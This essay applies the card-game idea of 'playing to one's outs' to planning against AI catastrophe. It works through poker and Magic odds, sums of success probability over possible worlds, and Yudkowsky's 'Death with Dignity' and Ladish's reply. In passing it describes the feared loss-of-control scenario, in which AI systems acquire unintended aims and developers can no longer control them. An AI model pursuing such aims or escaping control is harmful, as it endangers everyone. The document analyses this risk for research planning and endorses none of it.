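# Playing to one's outs: planning for the worlds where AI catastrophe can still be avoided

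## What an out is, and the arithmetic of planning for one

Playing to one's outs is a strategy for losing positions. An out is an event, perhaps an unlikely one, that would make winning possible. A player who is far behind looks for an out and chooses the move that helps most if it happens, even if another move would make the expected defeat slower or smaller. The phrase comes from card games. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Jeffrey Ladish, 2022) brought it into debates about artificial intelligence, where it now describes how some people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe choose their work. They look for possible futures in which catastrophe can still be avoided, and ask what research or policy would help in those futures.

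The reasoning is sound in card games but can go badly wrong elsewhere. A few lines of arithmetic explain the difference.

### Outs at the card table

In poker an out is an unseen card that would turn a hand that is probably losing into one that probably wins. Take Texas hold 'em, where each player holds two private cards and combines them with shared cards that the dealer turns up in stages: three at once (the flop), then a fourth, then a fifth. A player holds two spades, and the flop brings two more. One more spade would make a flush, usually a winning hand. The pack has thirteen spades and the player can see four, so nine remain among the 47 cards the player cannot see. The chance that the next card is a spade is 9/47, about 19%. If that card misses, the chance on the last one is 9/46. Missing both times has a probability of 38/47 × 37/46, about 65%, which leaves 35% for making the flush.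 (Some of those nine spades may be in opponents' hands. The sum stays the same, because the player has no idea which.)

Outs are harder to count when they depend on the opponents' cards. Suppose a player holds the ace and ten of diamonds, and the four shared cards are the king and seven of diamonds and the jack and five of spades. Nine cards would give this player the best possible hand. Another nine might also win, depending on what the opponents hold. The player therefore has between nine and eighteen outs but cannot know exactly how many.

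A player with no outs is "drawing dead". For example, someone who needs a spade on the last card to make a flush is drawing dead if an opponent already has a full house, because the flush would still lose. The player usually can't tell, since the hand looks to them like an ordinary flush draw with nine outs.

Poker players also weigh their chance of winning against the cost of staying in. If the pot holds $100 and staying in costs $20, a player needs to win at least 20 times in 120, about 17%, to break even, so a 19% chance is just enough. If staying in costs $30, the player needs about 23% and should fold. Folding is a real option in poker because a player who folds loses less than one who stays in and loses.

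In a single game of Magic: The Gathering, a narrow loss earns a player nothing. Two players cast creatures and spells to bring each other's life total down to zero, and each draws a new card every turn. Wizards of the Coast's *Playing Ahead Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy article from the game's publisher, defines an out as a card or situation that has to turn up for the player to win. Its main example is a professional match in which Craig Jones, well behind against Olivier Ruel, drew Char, a spell that deals damage. Jones aimed it at Ruel instead of the obvious target, Ruel's best creature. Killing the creature would have kept Jones alive for a few more turns, but he would still have been losing. Aiming at Ruel made sense only if Jones's next card could win the game, and he drew Lightning Helix, which dealt the last three points of damage.

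The same article works through a case more slowly. A losing player can come back only by drawing End Hostilities, a card that clears the board of creatures. Playing for that card means holding a creature back in hand, where the sweep can't touch it, and throwing another in front of an attacker to save life points. There are four ways the game can go:

| | The card does not come | The card comes |
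|---|---|---|
| Play normally | Loss | Even board, low life total, probably a loss |
| Play for the card | Loss | Even board, more life, a creature in hand, probably a win |

The left-hand column is the same in both rows, so a player gives up nothing by playing for the card, whether the deck contains four copies of End Hostilities or one.

An out can be a card or a mistake by the opponent, such as a bad block against an attack that looks reckless. A player with several outs has to ask how likely each one is and whether a single line of play can serve them all. When a player can't see any outs, Wizards of the Coast advises keeping the board complicated, with more creatures on both sides and more decisions the opponent could get wrong, so that something unforeseen can happen. This differs from betting on a particular card, but it is reasonable when the player doesn't know their outs.

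### What the pessimists fear

People disagree about whether humanity is in a losing position with AI. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, describes two broad paths to the catastrophe people fear: someone uses very powerful AI as a weapon, or people lose control of it. Those who expect the worst mostly fear loss of control. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with current techniques, it will end up with aims nobody intended, and human extinction is the near-certain result. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute, fears that AI systems will rapidly improve other AI systems and developers will lose the ability to control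 what they are making. He thinks slowing down partway would be painful, partly because the companies' security is weak and someone could steal a system they were holding back.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Soares puts the chance that humanity does not have another ten years at more than 50% (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Christiano told an interviewer that the risk of AI taking over within the next year looks more like 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. These estimates aren't directly comparable because they concern different events over different periods. Only Soares's figure makes him a pessimist in the strict sense of thinking catastrophe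 more likely than not.

Nobody has a good method for producing such numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, gives 10 to 20% but told CNN that anyone who offers a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project with much lower estimates, in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

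Harford's further complaint, which matters more for planning, is that even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose strategists carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider what form the computing would take. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them decide whether to keep building mainframes while customers moved to laptops and games consoles. A single figure for the chance of doom has the same defect. Two people can agree on 80% and disagree about what to do next, because one thinks the remaining hope lies in an international treaty and the other in a research breakthrough.

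Soares is pessimistic but says he does not think the outcome is inevitable. Christiano says his estimate would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slow them down. Both therefore believe that the probability depends partly on what people do. A planner needs to know which actions change it, and by how much.

### The sum over worlds

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, distinguishes between acts, which the chooser controls, states, which the chooser doesn't control, and outcomes, which result from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of an umbrella, where taking it or leaving it is the act, rain or sun is the state, and getting wet is one of the outcomes. For AI, the states are ways the world might be, or "worlds" for short. In one world, alignment (getting an AI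 system to pursue the goals its developers intend) turns out to be fairly easy. In another, it is hard, but governments agree to stop. The only outcome considered for now is whether humanity avoids catastrophe.

The chance of success from an action A is then a sum over all the worlds w:

P(success given A) = Σ P(w) × P(success given A and w)

To get an action's overall chance of success, we multiply the probability of being in each world by the chance that the action leads to success there, then add up the results. The worlds must not overlap and must cover every possibility, and the action must not change which world is the actual one. If an action changes something else, such as how worried governments are, that change belongs in the chance of success.

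To compare A with another action B, subtract one sum from the other:

Advantage of A over B = Σ P(w) × [P(success given A and w) − P(success given B and w)]

The worlds fall into three groups. In *safe anyway* worlds, catastrophe does not happen under any of the actions being compared, so the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. In *lost anyway* worlds, catastrophe happens under all of them, so the bracket is 0 − 0 = 0. In *winnable* worlds, the choice can change the result. Only these worlds contribute to the difference between A and B.

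Suppose, for illustration, that a planner puts 30% probability on worlds that are safe anyway, 50% on worlds that are lost anyway and 20% on winnable ones. One research programme succeeds in 40% of the winnable worlds and a rival succeeds in 25%. The overall chance of success is 38% (30 + 8) with the first programme and 35% (30 + 5) with the rival, a gap of 3 points. If the planner is far more pessimistic and puts 5% on worlds that are safe anyway and 75% on worlds that are lost anyway, the totals fall to 13% and 10%, but the first programme still leads by 3 points.

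So a pessimist and an optimist can rank plans in the same order. Pessimism changes the ranking only if it changes how likely the winnable worlds look relative to one another. But it does lower what a plan is worth in absolute terms. If the total probability of the winnable worlds falls from 20% to 2%, the gap between the two programmes falls from 3 percentage points to 0.3. That matters if a plan takes money or harms other things people care about, just as the price of a call matters to the poker player. Small differences can still be worth a lot. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

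Whether a world is winnable depends on which actions are available. Suppose only a worldwide halt to AI development would prevent catastrophe. That world is winnable for someone who can help bring about a halt, but for a researcher choosing between two laboratory projects, it is lost whichever project they choose. People who disagree about whether a world is winnable are sometimes disagreeing about which actions are available.

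The two outer categories are also less clear-cut in practice. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth sorts worlds in roughly this way in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if that loop works for AI alignment, so people who want to reduce the risk should mostly work on worlds where it breaks. This is a good argument for shifting attention, but it depends heavily on how likely survival is when the loop works. Suppose the loop works in 60% of worlds and humanity survives in 90% of those. The other 10% still add 6 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe, which may well be more than a researcher could hope to remove anywhere else. Some of the worlds where the loop breaks may also be beyond anyone's help, so a researcher would need to set those aside too.

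### When setting worlds aside does no harm

Only winnable worlds affect the choice, so a planner can ignore the others. This is called *conditioning* on a proposition, which means reasoning as if it were true. The Magic player conditions on drawing End Hostilities.

The sure-thing principle justifies the move. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, trace it to Leonard Savage, who introduced it informally to motivate the axioms of his theory of expected utility. A weak version in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* fits the card game exactly. Suppose the truth of some condition E does not causally depend on the choice. If two acts lead to the same outcome whenever E is false, the chooser can decide between them by comparing them on the supposition that E is true.

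Both requirements hold in the End Hostilities case, because the order of the deck does not depend on how the player blocks, and without the card the player loses either way. In a slightly different game, the blocks can affect whether the card arrives in time. Ferguson, in *Don’t Concede Early. Play To Your Outs. Win More Magic*, describes a game he could win only by drawing one card, Colossal Growth. Blocking with both of his small creatures at once would have given him one fewer turn, and so one fewer draw. He sacrificed them one at a time, and the card came on the third draw. Since his blocks affected whether he would reach the card in time, he had to count draws instead of just supposing he would draw it, even though its position in the deck was fixed.

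In plans about AI, the planner must judge every option on the same set of worlds, and no option may do damage outside that set.

The same-set rule holds because conditioning on a set of worlds means dividing each plan's contribution there by the probability of the set. This keeps the plans in the same order if every figure is divided by the same number, but dividing them by different numbers can put them in any order.

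The rule about damage is needed because a set-aside world can be ignored only if no option changes its outcome. "Safe anyway" means safe under every option in the comparison, so a reckless option can take a world out of that category. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards high ratings, may be an example. Wentworth argues that it fixes some problems in the short run but makes the rest harder for people to see. If he is right, it could make some worlds unsafe where ordinary trial and error would have worked. Overlooking a benefit outside the set would also distort the ranking, but overlooking damage is worse because the damage can make a plan worse than doing nothing.

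### Two plans

Both rules fail in the following example. Suppose there is enough money and staff for only one of two plans. Plan X can work only in a set of worlds with a total probability of 2%. In those worlds it succeeds 60% of the time, and without it, catastrophe would be certain. Plan Y adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success in a different set of worlds, which have a total probability of 30%.

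Suppose Plan X helps only in worlds with a combined probability of 2%, where it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Plan Y helps only in worlds with a combined probability of 30%, where it raises that chance by 10 points. Over all worlds, Plan X adds 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points and Plan Y adds 0.30 × 10 = 3 points. If each plan's supporters assume they live in a world that suits their plan, they will count 60 points for Plan X and 10 for Plan Y, which makes Plan X look six times as good even though Plan Y adds more overall.

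Conditioning would have worked if both groups had used the same set of worlds. The two slices together have a probability of 32%. Within that combined set, Plan X adds 1.2/0.32, or 3.75 points, and Plan Y adds 3/0.32, or about 9.4. The plans are in the right order, and the ratio between them is the same as in the full sum.

Plan X might also do harm. It could be a public campaign that makes officials less willing to listen to anyone else, or a secret project that damages cooperation between companies if it leaks. If it lowers the chance of success in Plan Y's worlds by 5 points, that loss is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points overall, which is more than the gain of 1.2.

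| | On its own favoured worlds | Over all worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X, no damage elsewhere | +60 points | +1.2 points |
| Plan Y | +10 points | +3 points |
| Plan X, with damage in Plan Y's worlds | +60 points | −0.3 points |

With the damage included, Plan X is worse than doing nothing. Its supporters would still see 60 if they looked only at the worlds it was made for. Even small damage can have this effect, because anything above 4 points in Plan Y's worlds outweighs the whole gain.

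A long shot can still be the better choice. If the worlds that suit Plan X had a probability of 6% instead of 2%, and the plan did no damage, it would add 3.6 points and beat Plan Y. But nobody can look up whether the figure is 2% or 6%. It comes from the same sort of judgement that Hinton calls a wild guess, and the person making it is often the person who wants to carry out the plan. The probability also falls quickly as a plan depends on more assumptions. Three independent assumptions, each with a 27% chance of holding, have about a 2% chance of all holding, but a planner who adopts them one at a time may never multiply the odds. Yudkowsky had this danger in mind when he argued against betting on one's own scheme.

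## Yudkowsky's argument against betting on one's own scheme

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard to, so people working on the problem should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Most of the post consists of questions from an imaginary reader and Yudkowsky's answers. At one point the reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and has heard strong arguments that it can't work. The reader asks whether they should act as if the scheme will succeed, since everyone dies anyway if those arguments are right.

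Yudkowsky's answer is no. He gives several reasons, and they vary a lot in strength.

### How much of the post was a joke

The date and the title left many readers unsure whether Yudkowsky meant any of it. Near the end, the imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then tells the reader to choose which mental world to live in. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, posted a clarification in the comments that Yudkowsky and Soares had both endorsed. Bensinger wrote that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, though readers shouldn't take a phrase like "0%" literally. He added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. Bensinger had surveyed them about a year earlier, and the five who replied put the chance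 of AI going badly wrong at 66% to 98%.

Yudkowsky had raised the serious idea before he wrote the post. In September 2021 he answered questions from an invited group in an online chat, and MIRI published the transcript that November. Someone asked how he would reallocate researchers if he were dictator, and he said he didn't know. He saw no way to win through hard work alone, but people could hope for a "miracle" and prepare for it. By a miracle he meant a good surprise that contradicts some part of his picture of how things work. This is an unknown out, because nobody has identified it in advance. Preparing for one meant doing as well as possible on the mainline, the course of events he thought most likely, because that would leave people better placed if the surprise came.

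Yudkowsky objects to choosing one improbable out and then living as though it had already happened, not to outs in general. He and Ladish, who proposed "play to your outs" as a better slogan, therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

### The case for acting as if the scheme will work

The argument Yudkowsky attacks is better than it sounds, because if every other plan leads to catastrophe in every world, backing the scheme is the best choice, however small its chance of working. The Magic player who plays for End Hostilities is right to reason the same way.

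The argument fails if another plan could lead to survival in worlds where the scheme can't work. The planner can also go wrong by starting to believe the scheme will work instead of just supposing it for the comparison.

Yudkowsky's quickest answer is that anyone who conditions on something that isn't true on the mainline has stepped out of reality. This is too strong as stated, because a proposition can be unlikely without being false, and a card player can plan for a card without expecting it.

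*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short gloss on the post, gives a better reason. People often do nothing when a goal looks out of reach. To keep going, they can change their beliefs, by deciding that survival is likely after all, or change their goal, by aiming to improve the odds of survival. People draw inferences from a false belief, so someone who has decided that survival is likely will start to make worse predictions about AI in general, and sillier decisions. Changing the goal does less damage. This argument rests on human psychology and wouldn't apply to a planner who could keep a supposition separate from their beliefs, but few people can be sure they can do that.

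It is also unclear whose picture of reality to trust. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes a search through old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, which gave the impression that a series of dramatic, confident beliefs about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work, and that the older ones had turned out wrong. If that is fair, someone who plans for worlds he doesn't expect may be more realistic than he is. The advice to keep an accurate picture of reality is still good, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's picture is accurate.

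### Surviving worlds and unknown outs

In the reply he considers most fundamental, Yudkowsky says that people in the surviving worlds kept an accurate view of an awful situation and tried to improve their chances. Then something they had not chosen in advance turned out better than they expected, and they had the resources and good sense to use it. He thinks some good surprise is much more likely than the particular one a given scheme needs, and that people committed to a scheme will be unable to use a different one.

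This argument disputes the claim that nothing except the planner's scheme can work. Suppose a planner puts 1% on worlds where the scheme is workable, and full commitment would succeed in half of them. The scheme is then worth 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that unknown outs have a total probability of 4%, and that general readiness (capable teams, honest communication, a clear view of the problem) raises the chance of using one successfully from 20% to 40%. Readiness is then worth 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points, more than the scheme. The two are worth the same if unknown outs have a total probability of 2.5%, and below that the scheme is worth more. At 2%, for example, readiness is worth only 0.4 points.

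So the claim that all the value lies in worlds where the scheme works is false if any unknown outs exist and readiness helps with them. Whether readiness is the better choice still depends on how probable the unknown outs are compared with the known ones.

The best support would be a track record, which someone could compile by checking whether the developments that later helped were among the hopes researchers had written down beforehand. Yudkowsky offers no such record. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither experts nor forecasters reliably predict AI developments, and people who can't foresee developments in general probably can't foresee the helpful ones. This support is weak, though, because poor forecasting might mean only that planners misjudge the odds of the outs on their list, and the list itself might be nearly complete.

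Yudkowsky also thinks that most surprises make things harder. He writes that an engineer who is badly wrong about rockets should expect an explosion, not a rocket that lands on target with half the fuel. He can believe this and still think that unknown outs offer more hope than any single scheme, since the chance of either may be very small. But the planner then has to compare two small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

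No form of readiness is useful for every surprise. Yudkowsky's example in the 2021 discussion was the ability to run sizeable machine-learning projects in secret, with trustworthy people. He thought any world that got a miracle would plausibly need this, because using the miracle would take time and published work would let less careful groups catch up. That reasoning makes sense for a technical breakthrough, but the ability to run secret projects would help much less if the surprise were a treaty.

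In the same discussion, someone asked about making the public afraid of AI research to make every project harder. Yudkowsky doubted it would help. He asked what purpose the delay would serve if everyone still died at the end, and he feared that officials would respond by racing to build AI first. He also couldn't see how the plan would lead to victory. MIRI has since made an international halt its main hope, so even its view of which outs were worth preparing for changed within a few years. This change is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that people should avoid committing everything to the outs they can currently name. It is also a reason to check whether "general" preparation is really aimed at the kind of surprise its builders would most like.

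Bensinger's own list of useful work shows that general preparation is hard to separate from planning for particular miracles. Much of the list is general, such as clearer thinking, resolving major disagreements, and building a team that can run first-rate machine-learning experiments. But he also suggested thinking about which miracles are relatively plausible, what evidence would reveal each one, and how people should act on it, which is close to making a list of outs. One reading of the post in the comments goes further and allows a specific bet. On this reading, a plan should ideally either look likely to work already or suit many different scenarios. If no plan does, the chosen one should at least need only one miracle, and that miracle should be unusually likely.

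### Counting the assumptions

Yudkowsky next complains that people make more than one convenient assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it's true and assume it away as well. If there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, he writes, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever". In his experience, people don't notice how often they do this.

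Suppose each assumption has a 30% chance of being true, independently of the others, and the scheme succeeds half the time when all of them hold:

| Assumptions | Chance that all hold | Value of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15 points |
| 2 | 9% | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.35 points |
| 4 | 0.81% | 0.41 points |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.12 points |

Suppose a duller plan would add 4 points and needs none of these assumptions. The scheme is worth much more than the dull plan at first, and still slightly more after the second assumption. After the third it is worth about a third as much, and by the fifth about a thirtieth.

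A planner who says "if that's true, I'm doomed" at the third step is mistaken, because only the scheme is doomed and the planner could still switch to the other plan. Each new piece of bad news should prompt the planner to reconsider which plan to follow, but the habit Yudkowsky describes prevents this.

His limit of one assumption is still too strict if he meant it literally. Two independent assumptions that are each 60% likely have a 36% chance of both holding, which is better than a single assumption at 20%. The figures in the table are also correct only if the five assumptions are independent. If they would all hold for much the same reason, perhaps because alignment is easier than it looks, then the first might be 30% likely and each later one 70% likely given that the earlier ones hold. All five would then have a chance of 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 7%, which is thirty times the figure in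 the table.

Compounding therefore doesn't refute the expected-value argument. A planner who multiplied the probabilities and compared plans again at each step could use the argument safely. Yudkowsky claims that real people don't do this. He bases this on his experience, and a later planning experiment with a puzzle game gives some direct evidence that people slip into convenient assumptions.

### Plans that look good in theory

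Yudkowsky also thinks people's initial estimates of their schemes' chances are much too high. He argues that AI alignment is an unprecedented problem, with a small target and powerful forces that nobody can fully test in advance. He compares it to building prototype rockets or securing computers, but thinks alignment is worse. For a problem like this, he says, a scheme that seems certain to work even to him might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none.

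Nobody could use that as a literal rule for correcting probabilities, but the direction of the correction is reasonable. It lowers the estimated chance of success most for plans with many steps. If a plan has eight steps that must all succeed, and each looks 95% likely, the plan appears to have a 66% chance. If the true figure for each step is 70%, the real chance is under 6%. A plan with only one such step would fall from 95% to 70%.

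The expected-value argument can survive this correction, since a small chance may still be the best one available. The argument fails if the true chance is exactly zero, but Yudkowsky hasn't shown that it is. The correction also applies to his own alternative, because assembling a secret research team of trustworthy people is the sort of project that runs into unexpected trouble too. If two plans lose the same fraction of their value, their ranking doesn't change. To rank the scheme below its rivals because of the correction, the planner needs a reason to think it will lose more than they do, such as having many steps that must all succeed.

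People also disagree about how hostile the domain is. Yudkowsky's discount is most plausible if the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again, and much less plausible if the trial and error that Wentworth describes still works.

### Harm, and lying for a good cause

Yudkowsky's last reply is that desperate schemes usually do harm because of the way people arrive at them. Someone who answers every objection with "otherwise we're all doomed anyway" no longer weeds out bad ideas as they normally would. One commenter caricatured the result as somebody starting a third world war because it might give humanity a 2% chance of aligning AI. Even a harmless scheme takes people and money away from work that might help on the mainline.

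The post's imaginary reader then suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and attract resources. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate even with one another. If an unexpected hope appeared, the liars would need the trust of everyone they had deceived. He compares such lying to robbing a bank and giving the money to the poor. Some people who hear the idea think at once of the chance of getting caught, the cost to other bank customers and the loss of trust. Others think only of how grateful the poor would be. Yudkowsky advises this second group to leave expected-utility reasoning alone and follow their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

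In the sum over worlds, a harmful scheme breaks the rule that no option may do damage in the worlds the planner has set aside. This can defeat the expected-value argument, but only if some of those worlds are winnable. If none are, damaging them would not lower the chance of survival, though it could still be very wrong, because it might hurt people in the time they had left. So as an argument about survival, the harm reply depends on the claim about unknown outs.

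Yudkowsky's warning applies much more strongly to secret projects, public scares and anything that relies on deception than to an unpromising line of alignment research. A mathematician who spends two years on such research deceives nobody, and the main loss is whatever else those two years could have produced. Any fair comparison of plans already includes that loss.

### Measuring progress in log odds

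Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

Going from a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2% adds about one bit, as does going from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds. On this scale, a project can make worthwhile progress without being a complete plan for survival. Ten projects that each doubled the odds would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to just over 50%. Yudkowsky tells readers not to count on that, because he expects only a handful of projects to contribute and further bad news to undo their gains.

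Christiano disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its wording, but he thought this measure was the right way for a pessimist to prepare for good surprises. In his view, people who say "if there's a chance, it has to be X" have often doomed themselves from the start and would do better to fight for whatever seems to improve the odds.

Christiano also thought that using log odds would help people with different outlooks compare projects. Suppose he puts the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and researchers then solve a problem both consider extremely important. Christiano's estimate might fall by half, to 10%, and Yudkowsky's by about a hundredth, to 98%, which looks like a huge disagreement about the value of the research. In log odds, the gain is about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky, so they nearly agree about the research but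 disagree about how much else has to go right.

Christiano sketched a model in which this works exactly. Humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold t. Nobody knows what the quality will be, but it follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one) with mean m and spread s. Then

P(survival) = 1 / (1 + e^((t − m)/s)), so log odds of survival = (m − t)/s

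using natural logarithms. Work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, wherever the threshold is. An optimist and a pessimist can disagree about t and still agree on what the work is worth. The result depends on the shape of the curve. With much heavier tails, the same work would add less to the log odds the further away the threshold was.

Another commenter objected that a planner who maximises expected log odds will sometimes choose a lower chance of survival. Suppose the choice is between a fixed 0.5% chance and a gamble that is equally likely to lead to a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. But its average log odds equal those of a 0.32% chance, so the log-odds planner refuses. Such a planner might also avoid learning whether the situation was better or worse than it seemed, because finding out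 would lower the expected score. The problem disappears if the planner calculates the overall probability before taking the logarithm, but then the logarithm has no effect on the choice, since the log odds go up whenever the probability does.

Yudkowsky largely accepted this. He replied that people should play for the actual probability of survival over the long run. Log odds are a guide for the short run, when the probability is very low and later opportunities will multiply earlier gains. He compared this to a gambler who stakes only part of a bankroll so as to keep playing. The commenter wasn't fully satisfied, because someone who expects to improve the odds repeatedly should already have a higher estimate.

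The same problem affects the choice between outs. Suppose a pessimist is 95% sure that humanity is in a grim world, with a 0.1% chance of survival, and sees a 5% chance that it is in a hopeful one, where the chance of survival is 50%. One project would add two bits in the grim world only, and a second would add one bit in the hopeful world only. Averaged over both worlds, the first project adds 1.9 bits and the second 0.05. But the first raises the chance of survival by 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.28 percentage points, while the second raises it by 0.05 × 16.7, or about 0.83. The second project's gain in survival is nearly three times as large, although it helps only in a world that the pessimist considers very unlikely. Yudkowsky's replies don't rule out choosing it, as long as the 5% is an honest estimate.

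## Ladish's proposal to play to one's outs, and the replies

Ladish answered Yudkowsky later the same month. The idea of playing to one's outs came from a conversation about the "dignity" post with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix, in which Rose brought up how good Magic players handle losing positions. Ladish was willing to assume that humanity is very probably doomed and that people should try to raise the log odds of survival, but he objected to the name. A search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and he found that image depressing. A Magic player who is far behind knows they will probably lose, but keeps playing carefully and stays ready to win.

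### Mostly a change of name

Ladish thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed. He told readers not to bet on one clever scheme. He wrote that someone with no outs should start looking for them, and that the search might take up most of their time. They could look for alignment methods that might work, for exceptionally talented researchers, or for policies that would gain time and ease the race between developers. In the comments he admitted that he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things that outs might require and hoping that somebody would come up with good outs.

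The card-game phrase doesn't quite fit, because a card player counts the outs before playing to them, whereas Ladish wanted people to adopt the attitude of a player with outs while they were still looking for some.

The strategies also differ slightly. One commenter noted that playing to outs can satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, while maximising log odds can't. A card player would prefer the earlier gamble, with its 0.55% chance of survival, to a fixed 0.5%, but a strict log-odds planner would not. Ladish endorsed log odds, so he probably didn't intend to change the rule, but his metaphor fits maximising plain probability better.

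All the evidence that the new name motivates people better is personal testimony. Ladish had talked to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Ladish himself was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" helped people like him, and not very confident that it should replace the older phrase for everyone.

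Some commenters had the opposite reaction. One preferred "dignity" because survival might depend on a miracle arriving at the last moment, and the people who had to use it would do better if they had come to terms with death years before. Another thought both attitudes had their place. They had needed something like a period of mourning, but didn't think mourning was the right mood for daily work.

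### Necessary conditions and comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky had complained about people who adopt "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that they need in order to keep hoping. In his post, Ladish considered the objection that talk of outs would encourage this. He admitted the risk, but distinguished such assumptions from things that have to work if humanity is to survive. He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to pick one of them and work on it, even if the others would probably not come together in time.

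The two differ in what happens if the assumption is false. If a necessary condition is false, every plan fails, so a planner can safely ignore those worlds. But some other plan might still work in the worlds where a comfortable improbability is false, and a planner who ignores those worlds will never notice it.

A researcher choosing between two AI safety methods to work on can assume that developers will adopt a good method if researchers give them one, because this is a necessary condition for either project to help. Someone choosing between safety research and a campaign for a worldwide halt can't assume this. It would be a comfortable improbability in that comparison, because a halt might work even if developers would have ignored the research.

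Ladish slightly blurs the distinction between things that must work to avoid extinction and things on a plan's "critical path". These may differ, because a plan's critical path includes whatever that plan needs, and a different plan might work without it. Very few conditions are necessary in every plan anyone could try.

A project can also be a long shot without relying on a comfortable assumption. Suppose one alignment method has a 3% chance of working in the world as it probably is. Another has a 30% chance, but only if AI systems turn out to be much easier to understand than expected, which is 10% likely. Both have a 3% chance overall. The second is more dangerous to plan around, because the person working on it may forget that the 30% depends on an unlikely assumption.

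### Multiplying the conditions

If success needs several independent conditions, its probability is their product. Suppose there are three, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5:

P(success) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose someone could raise any one of the three by 0.1:

| Condition improved | New product | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 2% | 1 point |
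| Second, from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Third, from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 1.2% | 0.2 points |

The gain equals the improvement multiplied by the probabilities of the other two conditions, so the same improvement adds most when made to the least likely condition. But equal improvements rarely take equal effort. If a year of work could raise the first probability only from 0.1 to 0.11, the total would rise to 1.1%, and the same year would be better spent raising the third from 0.5 to 0.6. The gain depends on the proportional increase, since doubling any of the three probabilities doubles the total.

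Someone who has chosen to work on the first condition can assume the other two while doing that work. If the first is a method for aligning a very capable AI and the second is that governments secure enough time to use it, the researcher should design a method for a world that has enough time. A method designed for a world with too little time might be useless in the only worlds where this plan can succeed.

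The researcher has to drop the assumption when comparing this path with a different one. If the researcher assumes that the second and third conditions hold, raising the probability of the first from 0.1 to 0.2 looks like a gain of 10 percentage points, but over all worlds it is a gain of 1 point. If the same person could add 2 points by working on an unrelated path, that would be twice as good, although it would look only a fifth as good to someone still making the assumption.

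Groups working on the same path help one another. If three groups each raise the probability of a different condition by 0.1, the combined probability becomes 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 3.6%. That is a gain of 2.6 points, while the separate gains in the table add up to only 1.7.

The formula also shows how Ladish could do useful work without knowing an out. Suppose two routes to survival both need the same condition. Everything else the first route needs has a 10% chance of going right, and everything else the second needs has a 4% chance. If the two routes never succeed together, raising the probability of the shared condition by 10 percentage points raises the chance of survival by 1.4 points, 1 through the first route and 0.4 through the second. Someone working on the condition needs to know only that both routes depend on it, not which one will turn out to be open.

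### When one success makes the others likelier

The figures so far treat the conditions as independent. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* that they are closely linked. He thinks that superintelligence is coming and that people must be able to steer it, "or nothing else matters". On his view, people will therefore have powerful AI to help with their other problems in every future worth planning for.

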